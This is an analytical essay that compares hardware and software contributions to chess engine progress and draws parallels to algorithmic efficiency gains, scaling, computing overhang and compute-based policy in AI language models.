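In the formula rating = log(log(compute)) + t, the first term is the contribution of hardware, with strongly diminishing returns, and the second is steady software progress over time t. Constants are left out, so the units are arbitrary. If computing power grows exponentially, so that log(compute) = t, the rating is log(t) + t and grows at a rate of 1/t + 1, where 1/t comes from hardware and 1 from software. Hardware contributes more to the growth until t = 1, after which software does. At t = 4, hardware provides a fifth of the growth.

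From t = 1 to t = 2, hardware adds log(2), or 0.69, to Elo and software adds 1, so hardware's share of the gain is 41 percent. The terms add, so the order makes no difference.

Converting the software gain to computation gives different answers. From t = 1 to t = 2, log(compute) rises from 1 to 2, a hardware gain of 1. The software of t = 2 requires a log(compute) of only 0.37 to reach the strength of t = 1, which saves 0.63. Hardware's share at the old strength is therefore 1/(1 + 0.63), or 61 percent. The software of t = 1 requires a log(compute) of 5.44 to reach the strength of t = 2, which is 3.44 more than the computers of t = 2 provide. Hardware's share at the new strength is therefore 1/(1 + 3.44), or 23 percent.

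| Period | Hardware's share in Elo | In computation, at the old strength | In computation, at the new strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 to t = 2 | 41% | 61% | 23% |
| t = 1 to t = 3 | 35% | 70% | 9% |

The answers differ more over longer periods. The formula does not fit chess closely, since it has no limit at perfect play and t = 1 does not correspond to any actual year. But it reproduces the pattern in Christiano's comparison of Fritz and Stockfish 8, where software mattered more at the higher standard.

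### When the old machine cannot run the new technique

Chess programmers disagree about whether an improvement counts as software progress if it needs a bigger computer. Czub, who issued the Mephisto challenge, proposed a strict test in October 2025. Under this test, an improvement that does not fit into the Mephisto's 64 KB of program storage and small working memory may be hardware progress.

Ronald de Man replied that the programmers of the 1980s had the same unfair advantage over Alan Turing in 1948, so by Czub's rule software had not progressed since then. Christopher Whittington, who gave bigger computers most of the credit, agreed that 8-bit processors were a poor standard, partly because they could not multiply. But he asked de Man whether extending a hypothetical endgame table from ten pieces to eleven, when more memory became available, would be progress in hardware or in software.

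De Man accepted that hardware had made the progress possible, mentioning the internet and the ability to test changes in many fast games. He still counted the result as software progress because the newer engine plays better on the same computer.

Much of this dispute is about which comparison to make. Czub's test measures the gain on the old computer, which is 500 points in the invented example, or zero if the new engine does not fit on it. De Man's test measures the gain on a computer that can run both engines, which is 700 points if that computer is the new one. Both tests have awkward consequences. Under Czub's, an improvement that needs 65 KB does not count, and the result depends on which old computer is chosen. Under de Man's, Whittington's larger table would count as software progress even if the same program had generated it and only the memory had grown.

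Kominek, who saw merit on both sides, called the relation between hardware and software a causal loop that nobody can fully unwind. He still concluded from his tests of Stockfish that better software had contributed much more than faster hardware. These views are compatible because his curves compare engines that exist and can't show which of them programmers would have written if computers had stayed slow.

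### Questions that do have answers

An experiment can answer a question about hardware and software if the question specifies the engines, the computers and their memory, the unit of measurement and how to treat development compute. Two such questions are how much Stockfish 9 gains from twice the time at a given time limit, and how much computation a 1995 championship team would have saved with the search and evaluation of Stockfish 8. Christiano estimates that saving at a factor of about 50. An experiment cannot determine what share of all progress since 1957 came from hardware unless the question also includes a rule for dividing the interaction between hardware and software.

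Christiano asked hippke for data that would answer many such questions. He wanted four speeds, for an old and a new engine each running on an old and a new computer. He also wanted four graphs showing how each engine's rating rises with nodes per move, with the old and the new amount of memory. Anyone with this data could calculate the split for either order, in Elo or in computation, at any strength the tests covered.

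An experiment could also measure some of the effect of development compute. Programmers could enter Czub's contest for the old Mephisto computer under two sets of rules, one allowing them to tune their engines on modern machines and the other limiting them to computers from 1993. The difference in strength between the best engines under each set of rules would show how much modern development compute adds on that machine.

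## What chess shows about algorithmic progress in AI

People have drawn several lessons about AI from computer chess. One is that methods built on large amounts of computation eventually outperform others. Another is that a better algorithm could suddenly make existing computers far more capable. Paul Christiano hoped to learn from chess how fast AI would improve if much more research went into its software. Researchers have since measured software progress in other fields, including language models, so we can check which of these lessons hold outside chess.

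### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the most successful AI methods in the long run are general ones that can use ever more computation. He named two, search and learning. In his account, researchers often prefer to build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and a simpler method running on a much larger computer eventually does better. Chess was an early example. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

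Deep Blue supports the argument less than it seems to, because its team chose to add chess knowledge instead of making the search faster. Stockfish's evaluation is a better example, because a trained network replaced a formula that programmers had refined for years.

Stockfish's search has not changed in the same way, and it still skips moves according to rules that programmers wrote. People still have to think of these rules, although a defender of Sutton could reply that computation chooses among them, since Fishtest's results determine which ones are kept.

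Sutton's essay gives advice about which methods to study and does not estimate hardware's share of progress. A method that can use more computation is itself an algorithm that someone has to invent. In a quotation on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as big, because progress depended on better ideas. After OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the way to use a bigger computer was to train a larger model. Better software had made the extra hardware useful, as it has in chess.

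### The overhang argument

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a possible "computing overhang". In this scenario, computers keep getting faster while nobody knows the right algorithm for general intelligence. When someone finds it, there is already enough cheap computing power to run a very capable system, perhaps in many copies. Society would have much less time to adjust than if AI had improved gradually along with computers.

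Chess supports part of this argument. In hindsight, there was a large overhang in the 1990s, which hippke estimates at roughly ten years. But programmers used it up gradually, through many separate improvements, and the Swedish rating list shows no leap as sudden as the argument implies.

Stockfish 8's programmers tested it on computers far more powerful than those of 1994, so nobody could have developed it in the same way then. Part of the overhang was therefore out of reach at the time. A similar limit could apply to AI if finding better algorithms requires experiments on large computers.

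### Christiano's question

Christiano wrote *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* to help predict how much AI would improve if AI systems did much of the research. Software research could then grow enormously, even if the number of computers did not. Chess could help because it has an unusually long record and a consistent measure of performance.

The results from chess suggest only moderate gains from software alone. Over about two decades, better software reduced the computation needed to play at the 1995 level by a factor of about 50. The estimate of r for Stockfish, about 0.83, is slightly below the threshold for runaway growth. If AI behaved the same way, progress from software alone would gradually slow.

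Progress in chess would have been a poor guide to the rate of progress in language models, though. A factor of 50 over 21 years is about 20 percent a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 50 takes 26 months. The returns to research effort could still be similar in both fields, because spending on AI research has also grown very fast.

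### Whether chess is a fair sample

One commenter on Christiano's post objected that researchers study chess because its progress has been slow and steady. A problem solved by one brilliant idea would not have half a century of progress to study. The commenter wrote that a single paper had cut the computation needed for some problems by 20 orders of magnitude, while nearly all the improvement on others had come from hardware. Anyone using chess to learn about advanced AI would first have to show that the two are alike.

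Christiano replied that he knew of very few such breakthroughs on problems that people already cared about, because researchers usually find the big ideas before a problem becomes important. He also saw machine learning as a slow accumulation of small tricks, much like chess programming. Someone who studies several fields should predict a new one better than someone who dismisses each as different.

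This is a good reason to study chess alongside other fields, but a weak reason to rely on chess alone. Researchers can also favor fields with fast progress when choosing what to study. According to excerpts from Grace's study on the AI Impacts page, integer programming attracted attention because it had improved so much, with some algorithms roughly doubling in speed each year. SAT solvers, which check whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, improved only 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions, but surveys that chose their test problems afterward found much faster progress.

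The same commenter suspected that the consistency of chess performance was another sign of selection. Christiano thought that having a single measure mostly makes the data cleaner. Image recognition researchers had moved on to harder and harder tasks, so their results were more difficult to compare over time. This has become a serious problem for language models, since one model can be better than another on one measure and worse on a different one.

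### Computation for playing and for training

Most chess experiments vary the computation used during a game, but much of the cost of modern AI comes from training. Another commenter argued that Christiano's experiment would reveal little about AI unless it accounted for neural network training. Christiano replied that better network designs and better search methods are different kinds of improvement, but that research on each might still have similar returns.

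Some evidence suggests that computation in training and computation during play can replace each other. Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-type programs to play the board game Hex and found, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), that ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. hippke found that Leela, which uses a neural network, gained strength from extra computation in much the same way as older engines.

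Language models have since become more like chess engines, because many now use extra computation to reason about a problem before they answer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a common result in which performance improves steadily over a wide range of extra computation, then shows diminishing returns. The self-play experiments in chess are therefore more relevant to AI than they were when Christiano wrote in 2021.

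The difference still matters when comparing estimates of r, because the argument for runaway progress depends on how much research the same computers can do. Epoch AI points out that its estimates for computer vision concern training efficiency, and those for reinforcement learning concern how much experience a program needs. Neither is quite the quantity the argument depends on, so an r above 1 in those fields does not mean what it would for Stockfish.

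### The same measurements in other fields

The most direct equivalent of a chess match between eras is *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), by Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider. They ran solvers about 20 years old on a modern computer and modern solvers on a computer about 20 years old, and counted how many problems each could solve in a fixed time. The modern solvers on the old computer solved slightly more, so software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

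This comparison can show whether software or hardware contributed more without dividing the interaction between them. In the invented chess example with ratings from 2400 to 3500, the new engine on the old computer is rated 100 points higher than the old engine on the new computer. Software's gain is also 100 points larger than hardware's, whether each is counted first (500 against 400) or second (700 against 600).

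The closest available numbers for chess give the same ranking. Estimates based on hippke's matches put Stockfish 13's rating between about 2830 and 3200 on a mid-1990s computer, above Rebel 6's rating of about 2689 on a modern one.

In the results of Koch and colleagues for optimization programs, hardware accounts for 58 percent of the gain on linear problems and 43 percent on integer problems, counted in doublings. They warned that their figures greatly understate algorithmic progress, because modern programs solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. Comparing the 1995 version of Fritz with modern engines raises the same difficulty.

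In computer vision, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computation about every nine months, and had contributed roughly as much to progress as larger computers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used a fixed and fairly easy standard, the accuracy of the 2012 network AlexNet. By 2019 a network could match that accuracy with 44 times less training computation, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

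*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It also found that growth in computation contributed more to the improvement in performance than better algorithms did.

The table converts these results into yearly gains in efficiency. A factor of 2 means that a year of software progress halves the computation needed.

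| Field and standard | Computation measured | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, 2001 to 2020 | Solving a problem | 1.12 |
| Chess at the strength of 1995, 1995 to 2016 | Playing | 1.20 |
| Integer programs, 2001 to 2020 | Solving a problem | 1.23 |
| Stockfish, 2013 to 2024 | Playing | 1.55 |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012 to 2019 | Training | 1.7 |
| Image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu | Training | 2.5 |
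| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | Training | 2.8 |
| Language models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training | About 6 |

The pace of progress does not carry over from one field to another. Chess and the mathematical solvers improved much more slowly than neural networks. Part of the reason may be that neural network research is younger and has attracted more money, and that the neural network studies measure training instead of use. Within a field, the choice of standard also changes the yearly factor, from 1.7 to 2.5 in image recognition and from 1.2 to 1.55 in chess, although the studies differ in other ways too.

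### Gains that grow with scale

Newer versions of Stockfish save more computation in long games than in short ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports a much larger effect of this kind in language models.

Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important improvements from small models one at a time and found that these improvements accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other published improvements added less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, with Transformers. The Transformer's advantage grows as models get larger, and once they included that growth, they could explain a factor of 6,930.

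The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also emphasizes a correction in 2022, when developers changed how they divided computation between larger models and more text. On this account, a few large changes would explain most of the gain, whereas most of Stockfish's gain came from many small changes.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how a single improvement can look like a steady flow of new ideas. Suppose, using invented exponents, that a model's error falls as C^(−0.05) with an old method and as C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is training computation in units that make the two equal at C = 1. The old method needs C^1.2 to match what the new one achieves with C, so the efficiency gain is C^0.2. If developers use four times as much computation every year, the measured gain grows by 32 percent a year, even if nobody discovers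 anything after the first year.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to consider what this means for progress on a fixed number of computers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the software gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods might need just 2.5 × 10^25 to match the resulting model, a 2.5-fold gain.

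These are Christiano's two matches applied to training. Davidson concludes that the difference is small, because companies probably compare methods only months apart. It could still affect forecasts. In the example, the growth rate falls by about a quarter, which would lower an estimated r of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real figures.

Scale dependence also strengthens one part of the overhang argument. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a technique saves 10 percent of a small training run but makes a much larger run four times as efficient. If researchers discovered it only after computers could handle the larger run, they would get the fourfold gain all at once. Scale dependence slows progress on fixed computers, but it also makes the sudden gain from a late discovery larger.

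In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of better models and better training data. They combined publicly available training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Measured in doublings of efficiency, data accounted for about 65 percent of the gain.

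Data and models hardly interacted in these tests, unlike hardware and software in chess. Adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But Patel and Han tested only small models, on fairly easy questions. They think better model designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot show. Christiano would describe much of this as adaptation. Better data may also matter less for large models, because they have more capacity to absorb poor text.

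### Measuring progress in 2026

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training computation needed to reach the same capability, whether the reduction comes from algorithms or data. In chess, ratings measure capability. Language models have several measures, and in 2026 the leading companies published results showing how much these can differ.

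*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies all report how well their models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate brought as much improvement as more than five years at the old one.

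A sudden change in a trend does not prove that research suddenly became faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research together with larger computers. The jump on the Swedish rating list in 2008 likewise came partly from years of delayed hardware progress. If gw is right, OpenAI's case was also a small real example of an overhang, since the company had computing power that it could not yet use well.

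Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the same chart even though they are almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training.

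Reinforcement learning is one of those later stages, and the loss does not measure its effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) shows the two measures ranking models in opposite orders, since GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137. Progress on the capability indexes also did not speed up in 2026 as much as progress on the loss did.

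Chess has a milder form of this problem, since an engine's lead can shrink when measured in Elo while growing when measured in computation. But every chess measure comes from the results of games, while a model's loss and its score on difficult tasks measure quite different things.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in language models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable available, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, although this trend looks like the opposite of the Bitter Lesson.

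### Superhuman chess on a phone

Fogelson and colleagues use chess to argue that the most powerful computers do not always keep a useful advantage. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. A supercomputer would play better, but someone who only wants to beat humans has no reason to pay for one.

Their argument depends on whether the measure of success has an upper limit. Suppose one developer's effective computing power grows tenfold a year and another's threefold, and each tenfold increase adds 242 Elo, as in the regression by Thompson and colleagues. The gap between their engines then widens by about 127 Elo every year. Yet against a human rated 2850, an engine rated 3600 should score 98.7 percent and one rated 3800 should score 99.6 percent, a gain of less than one percentage point. The pattern would hold even if engine and human ratings were not exactly comparable, though the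 percentages would change.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that for any measure with an upper limit, the gap between two such developers eventually shrinks to zero. If a measure has no upper limit but behaves regularly, the gap shrinks to zero only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(compute)). If it grows at exactly that rate, the gap settles at a constant size. An Elo rating that rises with the logarithm of compute grows faster than this, so the richer developer keeps pulling ahead.

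Ordinary chess may not allow that for long, because draws limit rating gaps, as Fogelson and colleagues also note. Even the Elo gap between a phone and a supercomputer could eventually stop growing.

The same reasoning also matters for AI policy. If a harmful task requires only a certain level of ability, developers with small budgets may eventually reach that level. Restrictions on chip sales would then delay their access without preventing it. If the danger depends on being better than an opponent, as it may in attacks on computers defended by other AI systems, the developer with more computing power could keep its advantage. Fogelson and colleagues expect both situations to occur. They also warn that the gap can widen for a long time before it shrinks, and that companies may keep their best algorithms secret.

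Chess is a better example of running a program with limited resources than of developing one that way. The engines that people run on phones depend on testing and training that no phone could have done, and their developers chose to release the results for free. Fogelson and colleagues mainly consider developers who train their own models on small budgets, which is harder than running a finished model.

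Anthropic's figures suggest that the computation needed for training may be falling too. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum user worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computers will not work if capable models need so little computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and may not include the strongest ones. He roughly estimated that matching one of those with the newest methods would still take about 10^26 operations.
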